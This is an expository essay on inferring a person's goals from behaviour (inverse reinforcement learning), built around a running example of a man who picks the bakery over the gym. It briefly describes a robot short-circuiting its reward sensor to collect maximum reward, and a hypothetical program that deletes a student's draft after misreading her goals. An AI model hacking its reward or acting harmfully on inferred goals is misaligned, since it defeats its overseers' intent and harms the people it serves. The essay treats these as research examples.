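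In the economists' model, the agent always chooses the best option, but the value of each option varies from one occasion to the next for reasons the observer can't see. If these variations follow a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly those of the Boltzmann rule. Kang proves that no record of states and actions could distinguish the two models.

This equivalence matters to anyone who wants to correct mistakes. If we take Karl's gym visits as slips, an assistant might remind him about the bakery. In the economists' model, he makes no slips and wants exercise on the tenth evening, so the reminder would be a nuisance. The reward function and the policy are the same in both cases. An observer could therefore know the exact formula for Karl's choices and still not know which are errors, which is the question Christiano thought mattered most.

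### Choosing a reward by assumption

Economists usually remove the remaining freedom by fixing the reward of one action, called the anchor action, in every state. Rust's model uses engine replacement as the anchor and includes its cost. If the observer also knows the transition probabilities and the discount factor, the policy determines all the other rewards.

Kang calls the anchor a normalisation because it doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent, which is right while the transition probabilities stay the same. But suppose we set the rewards for the gym visit, the hour with friends and the hour at home to zero. The formula then yields the pastry reward, and we predict that Karl will stay at the bakery after his friends leave, which is wrong if he goes there for the company. An anchor is much safer when it records something the observer knows, such as the price of an engine.

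Researchers in machine learning often assume instead that rewards depend only on the state. Karl is in the same state, evening, whether he chooses the bakery or the gym, so neither choice can have a reward of its own. The difference between them must come from the following hour, and the formula yields the company reward. The two standard assumptions, applied to the same nine evenings in ten, give opposite predictions about what Karl will do when his friends move.

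Behaviour can sometimes refute the assumption about states, which is an advantage over an anchor. Cao and colleagues show that for many policies no reward satisfies the assumption. Where one does, they give a condition for identifying it up to a constant. Two states are linked if a person could reach either of them from the same state by choosing different actions. Chains of links must connect all the states, and either each action's outcome must be certain or the available actions must vary enough in their outcomes. In Karl's case, the hour with friends and the hour at home are linked through the evening, so we can compare their rewards.

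Another way to choose among rewards is to prefer simple ones. Ng and Russell already included an adjustable penalty that favours rewards that are zero in most states, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) apply the idea to people whose goals change over time. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the period, keeping each reward unchanged for as long as it can before switching to another. They prove that this gives the fewest possible switches and takes a manageable time to compute.

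If Karl trained for a race until June and then stopped, such an algorithm might find one change of goal in June, which seems sensible. A reward that changed every evening would fit his behaviour just as well, but the algorithm's preference for few changes excludes it. That preference is only as reliable as our reasons for thinking that people's goals seldom change.

### Watching the person in other circumstances

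More evidence can replace some of these assumptions. Suppose Karl's friends do move to the gym, and he now divides his evenings equally between the two places. If p is the reward for pastry and f the reward for an hour with friends, we have

p + 0.9f = 2.20

p − 0.9f = 0

so p is 1.10 and f is 1.22. Karl likes both. Armstrong and Mindermann's equation had two unknowns, and so did the observer's problem here until the friends moved and supplied a second equation. This only works if moving the friends changes neither what Karl wants nor how reliably he chooses.

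Cao and colleagues prove more generally that if we know how a person behaves in two sufficiently different environments, with the same reward function in both, we can recover the whole reward function up to a constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns "sufficiently different" into a condition that an observer can check. We set the rewards in the two environments equal and treat the values of the states as unknowns. With ten states, there are 20 unknowns, ten for each environment, and the equations must contain 19 independent constraints. That leaves only the constant undetermined, and no behaviour can reveal it. If the environments are nearly alike, the equations may still meet this condition, but small errors in the estimated probabilities can produce large errors in the reward.

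The two environments can also be identical if the discount factors differ. Suppose someone with Karl's tastes is less patient, with γ = 0.5. Under the pastry reward, the odds of choosing the bakery are still 9 to 1, but under the company reward they are about 3.4 to 1, because the hour with friends comes later and now counts for less. To recover a whole reward function this way, the observer must know both discount factors, and the actions must differ enough in where they lead.

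A deadline can help in a similar way. No choices follow the last step, so an observer who knows what the final outcomes are worth can work out the immediate rewards from the odds, up to a constant in each state. Earlier steps provide further equations. Cao and colleagues show that together these can identify a reward function that doesn't change over time, if the person could reach every state within the period and the available actions are varied enough.

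But some rewards never show up in choices. Suppose Karl is three units happier on sunny days, whatever he does. He can't affect the weather, so this doesn't change his decisions. Rolland and colleagues prove that observing any number of people in any number of climates would not reveal the effect, as long as nobody's actions influence the weather. This hardly matters for predicting what Karl will do. But an assistant looking for a flat for him in another city can influence how much sun he gets, and it can't learn from his past choices that he would care.

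Two recent papers examine how well these methods work on larger problems and with limited data. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the theory of identification to continuous states and actions, such as a car's position and steering angle. They also show that when a reward is a weighted sum of known features, the squared error in the weights falls in inverse proportion to the number of observed runs. Their error measure largely discounts differences that barely show in behaviour. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule to select one reward from all the compatible ones, and gives guarantees on the error in estimating it. With enough data, an observer can estimate that reward accurately, but it may still not be the one the person has.

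### How much ambiguity matters depends on the use

An observer may not need to identify the reward function. Skalse and colleagues judge ambiguity by how the observer plans to use the reward, so the ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same answer to the observer's question.

One of their results, encouraging for an amplifying system, is that the complete policy of a Boltzmann-rational person contains enough information to calculate the optimal policy for the same environment. While Karl's friends meet at the bakery, going there every evening is the best policy whether the reward is for pastry or for company. An assistant could therefore improve on his nine evenings in ten without knowing what he likes about the bakery. This partly answers the worry that a model of behaviour can only imitate, but it depends on treating his gym visits as mistakes. If Karl sometimes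 would rather exercise, as in the economists' model, his own policy is already the best one for him, and sending him to the bakery every evening would make him worse off.

The same information may be useless in a changed environment. Suppose the bakery has Karl's favourite pastry on half of his visits, and a visit is worth 2.20 to him on average. He might get 4.40 from a visit when his favourite is there and nothing when it isn't or, strangely, the reverse. If the bakery starts baking more and has his favourite nine times in ten, the average rises to 3.96 in the first case and falls to 0.44 in the second. We can make the new average any number we like by choosing more extreme values with the same original average.

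Skalse and colleagues prove this in general. If rewards may depend on the next state, then for any state and action whose transition probabilities change, the reward functions that fit the old behaviour can give any average reward. If rewards depend only on the present state and action, we can't redistribute them across next states in this way, but we still can't tell whether the person wants the pastry or the company.

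Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, warn that a reward function which reproduces the routes people take today need not predict what they will do when a road closes or a bridge gets a toll. They find that evidence about actual interventions is still limited. A transport planner may not need the full reward function, though. Rolland and colleagues give a condition under which any reward that fits the behaviour observed in two environments also yields an optimal policy in a particular third one, even if many rewards do.

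In a game, the environment includes the other players, so it can change whenever one of them adopts a new strategy. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) study a leader who chooses a strategy and a Boltzmann-rational follower who responds to it. In one of their examples, park rangers are the leader and poachers are the follower. If the rangers always use the same patrol plan, the poachers' choices reveal only how they respond to that plan. Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games even unlimited observations of this kind aren't enough for the leader to choose a nearly optimal strategy.

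In their solution, the leader tries different strategies, choosing those that will reveal the most about the follower's reward. The leader's expected loss from not knowing that reward then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of rounds, and they prove that no method can do substantially better in the hardest cases. An assistant that helps Karl every day is in a similar position to the rangers, because its help is part of his environment. If it reserves a pastry for him every evening, it never observes where he would go if no pastry were reserved.

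## What behaviour identifies when rationality is unknown

An observer who assumes that Karl is Boltzmann-rational can learn a lot about what he wants. But people also forget things, misjudge odds and give in to temptation, often in regular ways, and nobody has a complete account of how. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that if an observer doesn't know how rational a person is, the person's behaviour rules out no reward function. They also argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem.

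The observer already knows the person's complete policy π and how the environment works, so she would learn nothing from further observation. The policy picks one action in each state, and a reward function gives every action in every state a number between −1 and 1. A planner p maps a reward function R to a policy, and the pair (p, R) is compatible with π if p(R) = π. Each compatible pair is one possible explanation of the person's behaviour, and the observer has to choose among them.

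### Every goal fits every policy

Any reward function R is compatible with any policy π, because a planner p that produces π whatever reward function it receives satisfies p(R) = π. For example, Karl might want to become a chess champion but go to the bakery every evening because he would go there whatever he wanted.

Even if we say this isn't planning, and require a planner to respond to its reward function, we can still choose a planner that is perfectly rational for every reward function except R and produces π for R. On this account, Karl would pursue money or fame flawlessly if he wanted them, but he wants to succeed at chess, the only goal he pursues badly. Nothing he does counts against this, because we only see him with the goals he has.

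Armstrong and Mindermann treat the result as an instance of David Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. The same gap appears in the formula for how probable Karl's policy is if his reward function is R:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

where the sum runs over all planners. The observer can work out P(π | R, p), which is 1 if p(R) = π and 0 otherwise. But she also needs P(p), the probability that Karl has planner p in the first place, and his behaviour doesn't supply it. She has to bring some belief about which goals are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs normative assumptions.

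### What the wrong goal could cost

The regret of a policy is the reward it loses compared with the best policy available. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved a lower limit on regret for a machine whose reward signal may be faulty. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward. If any fault is possible, the robot can't tell whether it should stand in the shower or bake cakes. Karl's planner is like the faulty sensor because it comes between his reward function and what the observer sees.

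The proof pairs each reward function R with its opposite, −R. Let M be the highest total reward that any policy can earn under R, and m the lowest. Suppose an assistant's policy earns V under R. It then earns −V under −R, where the best possible total is −m. Its regret is therefore M − V under R and V − m under −R. These add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of M − m or more. M − m is also the regret of the worst possible policy under R. If we choose the R for which M − m is greatest, we get the theorem that, whatever the assistant does, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the largest regret possible. Karl's behaviour is compatible with every reward function, so it can't exclude that one.

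Suppose an assistant decides where Karl spends ten evenings, and under R each evening is worth 1 at the bakery and −1 at the gym. If the assistant always sends him to the bakery, its regret is 0 under R and 20 under −R. If it alternates, its regret is 10 under both, and no other plan has a better worst case. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a similar theorem and example. In the example, the best a policy can do is alternate between two states, which loses half of the attainable value.

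The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't imply that a sensible assistant would usually do badly. A peer reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper thought the theorem largely carried over what Everitt and colleagues had already proved, and that the paper's main contribution was its argument about simplicity.

### Three degenerate pairs for Karl

That argument uses three planner-reward pairs that nobody would accept as an account of a person. We can build them for Karl by treating his usual choices as a fixed policy. At breakfast he says he will go to the gym, and in the evening he goes to the bakery.

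- The indifferent pair combines a planner that produces Karl's policy for any reward function with a reward of 0 for everything.
- The greedy pair combines a planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for doing what Karl does, and 0 for anything else.
- The anti-greedy pair combines a planner that takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward with a reward of −1 for doing what Karl does, and 0 for anything else.

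| Pair | What Karl wants | How well he chooses | What an assistant would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Nothing | No choice is better than another | Anything |
| Greedy | To announce the gym and then visit the bakery, each for its own sake | Perfectly | Copy him |
| Anti-greedy | To do neither | As badly as possible | Keep him quiet at breakfast and away from the bakery |

All three are compatible with Karl's policy. In each state, the greedy planner picks the only action with a reward of 1, and the anti-greedy planner picks the only action with a reward of −1. In both cases, that is the action Karl takes.

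### Why new surroundings do not help

When Karl's friends moved to the gym, an observer could separate his liking for pastry from his liking for company, but only because she assumed she knew how he turned rewards into choices.

If she doesn't know the planner, each new environment only adds more states for the policy to cover. We can include the friends' location in the state, so that π covers evenings when they are at the bakery and evenings when they are at the gym. If Karl usually follows them, the greedy pair now gives him a reward of 1 for the bakery on some evenings and for the gym on others. The other two pairs can be adapted just as easily.

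The observer also cannot tell whether an agent likes or hates something. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R), so planner −p with reward −R produces the same policy as planner p with reward R in every environment. For example, Karl will follow his friends anywhere if he loves company and seeks out what he loves, or if he hates company and seeks out what he hates.

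### Simplicity as a tie-breaker

The numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 could continue with 31, but we expect 10 because it continues a simpler pattern. A preference for simplicity, or Occam's razor, lets us learn from data that would otherwise fit any prediction. We might expect it to help with Karl too, since the idea that he always does what he hates seems contrived.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. A million repetitions of "ab" have low complexity because a short program can print them, whereas a program that prints a million random coin tosses has to list nearly all of them. A simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit in its program.

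No compatible pair can be much shorter than the policy itself, because adding an instruction to apply p to R turns a program for the pair into a program for π. The degenerate pairs are only slightly longer than the policy. The indifferent pair adds "ignore the reward function" and "the reward is 0" to a program for π. The greedy pair adds a line that compares an action with the one π would take, and a short loop to find the action with the highest reward. The anti-greedy pair also needs two minus signs. Suppose the shortest program for Karl's policy takes a million bits, and none of these additions takes more than 100. Each degenerate pair then takes at most 1,000,100 bits, and no compatible pair takes fewer than 999,900.

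Armstrong said in a talk that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be ones like "humans are fully rational", which corresponds to the greedy pair. Under this explanation, every decision anyone makes is the best they could have made.

Negating a pair also adds very little complexity, even when the pair is sensible. The Karl who wants to be fit thinks the gym is shut, so he eats a pastry instead. His negation hates fitness, hates pastry slightly less, and always does what he believes will be worst for him. He also thinks the gym is shut, so he eats the pastry too. Either Karl would go to the gym if he learned the right opening hours. The two behave identically, and a program that picks the lowest number is no longer than one that picks the highest.

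Armstrong and Mindermann prove that if a programming language needs at most c extra bits for the additions, then the degenerate pairs are within c bits of the shortest compatible pair, and every pair is within c bits of its negation. They don't prove that c is small. They call a language reasonable if c seems "intuitively low enough", and give informal reasons to expect this of ordinary languages. The peer reviewer was right to want an upper bound on the constants, because an explanation 20 bits longer is about a million times less probable.

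### Is the reasonable account longer?

Armstrong and Mindermann think the reasonable account of Karl is much longer than the degenerate pairs, so a simplicity prior would probably not favour it. They present the claim about length as a conjecture because "reasonable" means in agreement with human judgements about rationality, and nobody can define that precisely.

They give three arguments. The first is that human error is intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable planner has to include this bias, its exact size for each person and product, and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The second is that judgements about rationality vary. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and some people change their minds about what is rational after hearing an argument.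 A pair that matches one person's judgements therefore contains information about the judge as well as about Karl. The third is that people have tried for thousands of years to find a simple way to infer goals from behaviour, and have failed.

These arguments make it plausible that the reasonable pair is long, but Karl's policy π is long too, because a human brain produces it. Suppose his brain contains goals and a procedure for pursuing them, and the shortest way to compute π is to compute p(R). The shortest program for π would then already contain the reasonable pair. The degenerate pairs would be slightly longer because we build them from π, so Occam's razor would favour the reasonable pair.

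Armstrong and Mindermann can answer that a pair also determines how much Karl loses by each choice. On the indifferent and greedy accounts he never loses anything, and on the anti-greedy account he loses one unit at every step. On the reasonable account, his losses form an enormous table. The reasonable pair determines both the policy and this table, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program that prints both. It must therefore be longer than the policy, unless some short program can compute the table from the policy.

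People dispute whether such a program exists. The reviewer first complained that the draft assumed there was none, and later found the explanation convincing. Nobody has found one, but that is only modest evidence, since people have tried very few of the possible programs. Still, the conjecture that none exists seems likely to be true. Evolution had no reason to divide the brain neatly into goals and a planner. The shortest program for Karl's behaviour may have dozens of parts, and somebody would then still have to decide which of them are his goals.

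Physicists can test a law by the events it predicts, but observing Karl cannot distinguish between the rival accounts of him, because they all predict the same behaviour. The argument therefore does not apply to physics, even though a "law" that simply lists every event is also compatible with everything physicists observe.

### Choosing the language

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. As Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge, we could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the reasonable pair and every other pair needs an extremely long program. The complexities assigned by any two languages differ by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator between them, but we can choose languages that make this constant as large as we like.

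So the simplicity result doesn't hold in every language, but this doesn't help an observer. She would need to know the reasonable pair before she could design a language that favoured it, and the language would then contain her normative assumption.

### Fast planners and competent planners

The greedy pair is short but seems slow to run, because its planner has to run π once for every action it evaluates. Penalising running time as well as length would still not exclude the indifferent pair, which takes about as long to run as the policy, and it would not reliably exclude the other two. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that a planner with access to its reward function's program can detect that the program merely wraps π, and then run π only once.

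Limiting the length of only the planner or only the reward function fails because one of the two is trivial in each degenerate pair. Requiring the two to have similar lengths would exclude all three pairs, but it would still allow a Karl who is indifferent at breakfast and greedy in the evening.

Another approach is to favour planners that are good at achieving goals. *Finding Goals in the World Model*, a 2022 proposal for an AI system that learns one person's values, measures competence by how rarely a random policy would do as well. It gives a goal more weight if the person is competent at it and if it is short to describe. In the simplest version, a goal's score is

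−log₂(share of random policies that do at least as well) − length of the goal in bits

Suppose Karl spends 90 evenings out of 100 at the bakery and 10 at the gym, and a random policy chooses between them by tossing a coin each evening. About one random policy in 2⁵⁶ spends at least 90 evenings at the bakery, so Karl scores 56 for competence at getting pastry. Only one in 2¹⁰⁰ matches his evenings exactly. We can assume that each goal takes 10 bits to state, and that listing Karl's gym evenings takes about 44 more bits if they follow no pattern, or 10 more if they follow a simple one.

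| Goal | Competence | Length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pastry | 56 | 10 | 46 |
| Fitness | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| Exactly what Karl does, gym evenings scattered | 100 | 54 | 46 |
| Exactly what Karl does, gym every tenth evening | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Anything but what Karl does, gym evenings scattered | 0 | 54 | −54 |

The anti-greedy reward scores badly, and a reward of 0 gains nothing either, because every random policy does equally well at it. But the greedy reward ties with the pastry reward when Karl's gym visits are scattered, and beats it easily when they are regular. Under the proposal, irrational behaviour should show up as lower competence rather than as complications in the goal. The example suggests that this holds for haphazard errors but not for regular ones, which include many human biases, because regular errors add little complexity to the goal.

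Fitness scores so low because nearly every random policy visits the gym more often than Karl does. From these evenings alone, the assumption that people are competent almost rules out a Karl who is weak-willed or has the hours wrong. This assumption is normative, and the proposal states it openly. The proposal holds that people probably come close to maximising some simple utility function they would endorse, but treats this as an empirical question. It also leaves open which simplicity prior to use.

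### Errors as sensible economies

Resource rationality is the idea that people make good use of limited time and brainpower, so much of what looks like bias is a sensible way to save effort. Suppose Karl thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the gym has extended its hours, and checking is worth the effort only if it gains him more than 1. A gym session is worth 4 more to him than a pastry, so checking would gain him 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 on average this evening, which is too little. Over the next hundred evenings, however, the expected gain is 20, so not checking looks like a mistake.

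An observer could use the theory to estimate which planners are likely, which would supply the missing P(p). But she first has to decide what effort costs Karl and how far ahead he should look, and if she can choose the costs freely, she can make any behaviour optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a version in which our biases were the best use of limited computation in our ancestors' environment. They think it would be extremely hard to apply, and object that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. Resource rationality is therefore a fairly demanding normative assumption.

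### Kosoy's view of irrationality

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, thinks it is very likely possible to infer a person's utility function from behaviour, by splitting the behaviour into rational and irrational parts. Kosoy argues that values would otherwise have to exist outside the physical universe.

It doesn't follow that values are non-physical. They could depend entirely on physical facts that behaviour doesn't reveal, such as the facts about the brain that Lewis gave his interpreter. There may also be no single right utility function for a person, which is compatible with values being physical.

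Kosoy makes a better argument in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), observing that we recognise irrational behaviour as irrational and that learning about it usually changes what we do. This suggests that irrationality isn't a basic part of what people want. It may come from limited information or computing power, errors that would shrink with more experience, or random noise.

Christiano's lookup table would show which habits Karl would keep after learning about them. If he starts going to the gym after reading a chart of his own evenings, Kosoy's test suggests that the bakery was a mistake. But the degenerate pairs fit his behaviour after reading the chart as easily as his behaviour before. On the greedy account he was right both times, because his reward function rewarded visiting the bakery until he read the chart and going to the gym afterwards. Treating the later behaviour as a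 better guide to his goals is a normative assumption. It seems a good one, but people also change their behaviour after a sales pitch, so an observer would have to say what counts as learning.

### Goals shorter than the behaviour they explain

Orseau and colleagues use AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, to show how a goal can be a useful part of an explanation. "It wants to win at Go" is much shorter than the long list of numbers that makes up the network that helped it play. Several researchers have tried to turn this idea into a definition. Kosoy's agenda, for example, proposes an algorithmic measure of agency called ADAM. Roughly, a policy counts as pursuing a goal if the goal has a much shorter description than any policy that would achieve it equally well.

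A rule of this kind excludes all three degenerate pairs. The greedy and anti-greedy rewards are about as long as the policy because they contain it, and any trivial policy does equally well when the reward is 0. However, a comment on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that an explicit optimiser, which simply searches for the best action, can be a very short program, so a strongly goal-directed system might get a low score. Counting computing time should help, since a short program that examined every possible game of Go would take far too long to run.

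Orseau and colleagues encountered a similar problem when they compared agents with mechanical devices. If only description length counts, a device can include a general interpreter that computes what any agent would do, so describing an agent as a device adds at most a fixed length. If running time counts too, agents have an unfair advantage because the method ignores the time they need to calculate their best action, so almost anything may look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the penalty on the length of goals, which is sensible but isn't derived from the observed behaviour.

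*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) is more sceptical. It holds that the same system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways, and questions whether behaviour can distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle.

These definitions come closest to refuting the simplicity argument, because they exclude the degenerate pairs by a general rule. But Armstrong and Mindermann claimed only that simplicity alone doesn't work, and the definitions add a requirement about how goals must relate to behaviour. We accept that requirement because it gives the right answer about AlphaGo, whose goal we already knew. We don't know whether it would be right about Karl. The short goal that best explains his life might be comfort, and he may not agree that comfort is what he wants.

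### People manage it

People judge one another's goals and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this agreement that people share normative assumptions that didn't come from observing behaviour, since their theorem applies to people as much as to machines.

Some of these assumptions may be simple. If Karl does better than a random policy at getting R, he does worse than one at getting −R, so assuming that people do better than chance is enough to choose between a pair and its negation. But we still couldn't exclude the greedy pair or tell which evenings are Karl's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions about planners and rewards would let an observer infer the rest from enough data, but they don't know which assumptions those are.

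## Models of human error and what happens when they are wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an observer can't get a model of human error from behaviour alone. She can instead write down mistakes that psychologists have documented, or have a program learn people's mistakes with the help of extra assumptions. Either way, the model will be at least slightly wrong, so she also needs to know how much harm a wrong model does.

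### Writing the mistakes down

Evans and colleagues modeled two kinds of mistake, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. Their program compares many possible agents, each with its own tastes, beliefs, impatience and random noise, and uses Bayes' theorem to work out which ones would probably have behaved as the observed agent did.

They also distinguish two ways of being weak-willed. Alice is naive, meaning she doesn't foresee giving in. She takes the shortest path to a vegetarian cafe, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Beth has similar tastes but is sophisticated, meaning she foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. If Karl is weak-willed, he is naive, because he sincerely says every morning that he will go to the gym. If he were sophisticated, he would foresee giving in and would walk home by another street.

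Weak will explains behaviour only if the goals have the right relative strengths. Suppose again that a pastry is worth 6 to Karl and k is 1. He will sincerely choose the gym in the morning only if it is worth more than 9, and give in by evening only if it is worth less than 12. If we initially treat every value from 0 to 20 as equally likely, the chance that the gym's value falls in that range is 15 per cent. If Karl instead has the opening hours wrong, he need only value the gym more than the pastry, which has a 70 per cent chance. His behaviour is therefore nearly five times as likely under the false belief as under weak will, before we consider how common each kind of mistake is.

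Evans and colleagues asked 71 people to explain a path like Alice's or Beth's, giving them no background information. Like the program, these people favoured false beliefs and simple preferences over weak will. Another 120 people, who knew that the agent had no false beliefs and had seen it choose the cafe before, gave temptation the highest ratings.

Another 50 people judged the agent that ate doughnuts twice and at the cafe once, and 54 per cent agreed with the program that the agent preferred the cafe. The margin of error was 7 points, so people may have been evenly split. Agreement with human judges is also a limited test, and Evans and colleagues themselves want a better standard. Such agreement shows that the program shares the judges' assumptions about error, but not that those assumptions are true.

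Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, modeled agents who plan only a few steps ahead, or who temporarily confuse their goal with a similar one. For example, someone spelling "pear" with lettered blocks might stack "paer". In one of their puzzles, an agent in a maze wants one of three gems, and each key works only once. The agent uses a key on the first door on the way to the red gem and then gets stuck at the second.

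Eighteen people recognised the red gem as the goal as soon as the first door opened, although they knew that the agent would never reach it. The new model also identified the red gem at that point, but a Boltzmann model assigned less probability to it and more to the yellow gem, which the agent could reach without a key. Across 16 scenes, the new model's judgements had a correlation of 0.87 with people's average judgements. However, the model was given a short list of possible goals in advance, so the scenes did not test whether it could tell if the agent wanted a gem at all.

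A mistake can even make a goal easier to infer, if the observer knows which mistake it is. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example in which a rational person avoids a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so an observer can't tell which one is. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows the observer which one it is.

### Learning the mistakes from examples

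Nobody has a complete list of human mistakes. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A program that attributed the delay to hyperbolic discounting might wrongly infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. Acting on that inference could harm the student, for example if the program deleted the draft so that they could write it again.

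Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the person's planner. They had to assume that the person plans the same way across similar tasks. That assumption still doesn't separate a goal from its opposite, so they also assumed either that the observer already knows the person's goals in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal. In the second case, they first trained the network on a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

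They tested both versions on simulated people in random mazes, 14 squares wide, with seven squares that carried a reward or penalty. The simulated people were of six types: optimal, naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident. Each type was simulated with and without Boltzmann noise, and the program received 8,000 demonstrations of each. The scores below are the share of the available reward that an assistant would collect if it planned perfectly for the goals it had inferred.

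| Method | Average of all 12 types (%) | Optimal person, no noise (%) | Optimal person with noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the person is optimal | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known goals | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
| Learn planner and goals together, starting near optimal | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 |
| Learn planner and goals together, without that start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
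| Assume the person is optimal, with an exact planner | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 |

On average, learning the planner worked better than either standard assumption. But without the near-optimal start, the score fell almost to zero, even though this version predicted behaviour better. When the person acted optimally and without noise, it predicted 72.4 per cent of moves in new mazes, compared with 63.6 per cent for the version that started near optimal. This supports Christiano's claim that inferring goals depends mainly on the model of mistakes, since predicting behaviour more accurately did not make the inferred goals more accurate.

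The last row gives the results for an exact planner, with no neural network approximating it. Shah and colleagues concluded that the approximation hurts performance more than learning the mistakes helps. That seems to undervalue learning a little, because the exact planner did better for all six types without noise but worse for five of the six with noise, and real people are presumably noisy. An exact planner that allowed for noise might have done better than both.

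No real people took part in these tests. Shah and colleagues also acknowledge that people probably make different mistakes in different tasks. Karl may always catch his train but often fail to get to the gym, so watching him at the station would teach an observer little about the mistakes he makes in the evening.

### What an observer can get wrong

A model of a person is misspecified when it wrongly describes how the person turns goals into behaviour. In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans described how an observer may be wrong about which actions a person can take, what information they have, or what their long-term plans are.

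If Karl's gym membership has lapsed, an observer who thinks he can still get in may conclude that he prefers to stay out. It may also be unclear what counts as an action. When someone attacks a pilot and the pilot hits back by reflex, the blow may or may not reveal anything about the pilot's values. An observer who uses a standard program to label actions in video has to accept its designers' decision about what counts as an action.

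Mistakes about what a person knows are probably more common. If someone walks to a cafe that has already closed, an observer who assumes they knew it was closed concludes that they wanted a walk. Someone who takes a drug that is widely known not to work may believe that it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want its side effects. If the observer doesn't account for forgetting, a person who keeps resetting forgotten passwords may appear to enjoy it.

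Long-term plans cause a different problem. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on the hundredth. A program that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A program that models the plan could predict all 100, but if a small error makes it get two days wrong, it scores lower than the program that is completely wrong about why the person does the task. Records of online activity make this harder, because they might show a student reading course notes every night but not the exam the student was preparing for.

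Steinhardt and Evans also simulated a woman who has nine days to finish a tedious paper and leaves it until the last day. After six days, a program that assumed she was optimal apart from random noise assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. When she finished it, the program treated her whole record as noise and returned roughly to its original estimate. A program that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

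### Small errors in the model

Observers can make models of human error more accurate but not perfect. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science. The practical question is whether an observer using a nearly correct model will infer approximately the right goals.

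Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that a very small error in the model of a person can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. When actions can vary continuously, they can construct such a case for any set of observations. Suppose Karl's only choice is when to leave work, and we have recorded three departures to the fraction of a second. In the constructed case, Karl behaves as our model predicts, except that he is unusually likely to leave at exactly those three instants. The instants are so brief that this hardly affects his overall behaviour, but we infer his goals from those three departures alone.

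Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist, and they also proved an encouraging result. Let θ stand for the unknown numbers in the reward function. If the person and the model both satisfy a condition called strong log-concavity, then

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model

where c is a positive number that measures how strongly the condition holds, and the error in the model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Roughly, the condition means that as a reward keeps increasing, an action that has become less attractive can't become more attractive again. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better shouldn't lead them to choose vanilla. This sounds harmless, although Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates it.

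Hong and colleagues' experiments were also encouraging. They recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers made their model more like these players, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily. But the only unknown part of the reward was a single number, the position of the pad. The program was built on the assumption that the players wanted to land there.

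### Which wrong models are tolerable

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allowed every possible reward function and asked which errors in the model would be harmless. No error is harmless if the observer assumes a perfectly optimal person. The Boltzmann model tolerates more errors. If the inferred reward only needs to have the same best policies as the true one, the Boltzmann model works for anyone who is most likely to take the best action in every situation and has some chance of taking any other, whatever pattern their mistakes follow.

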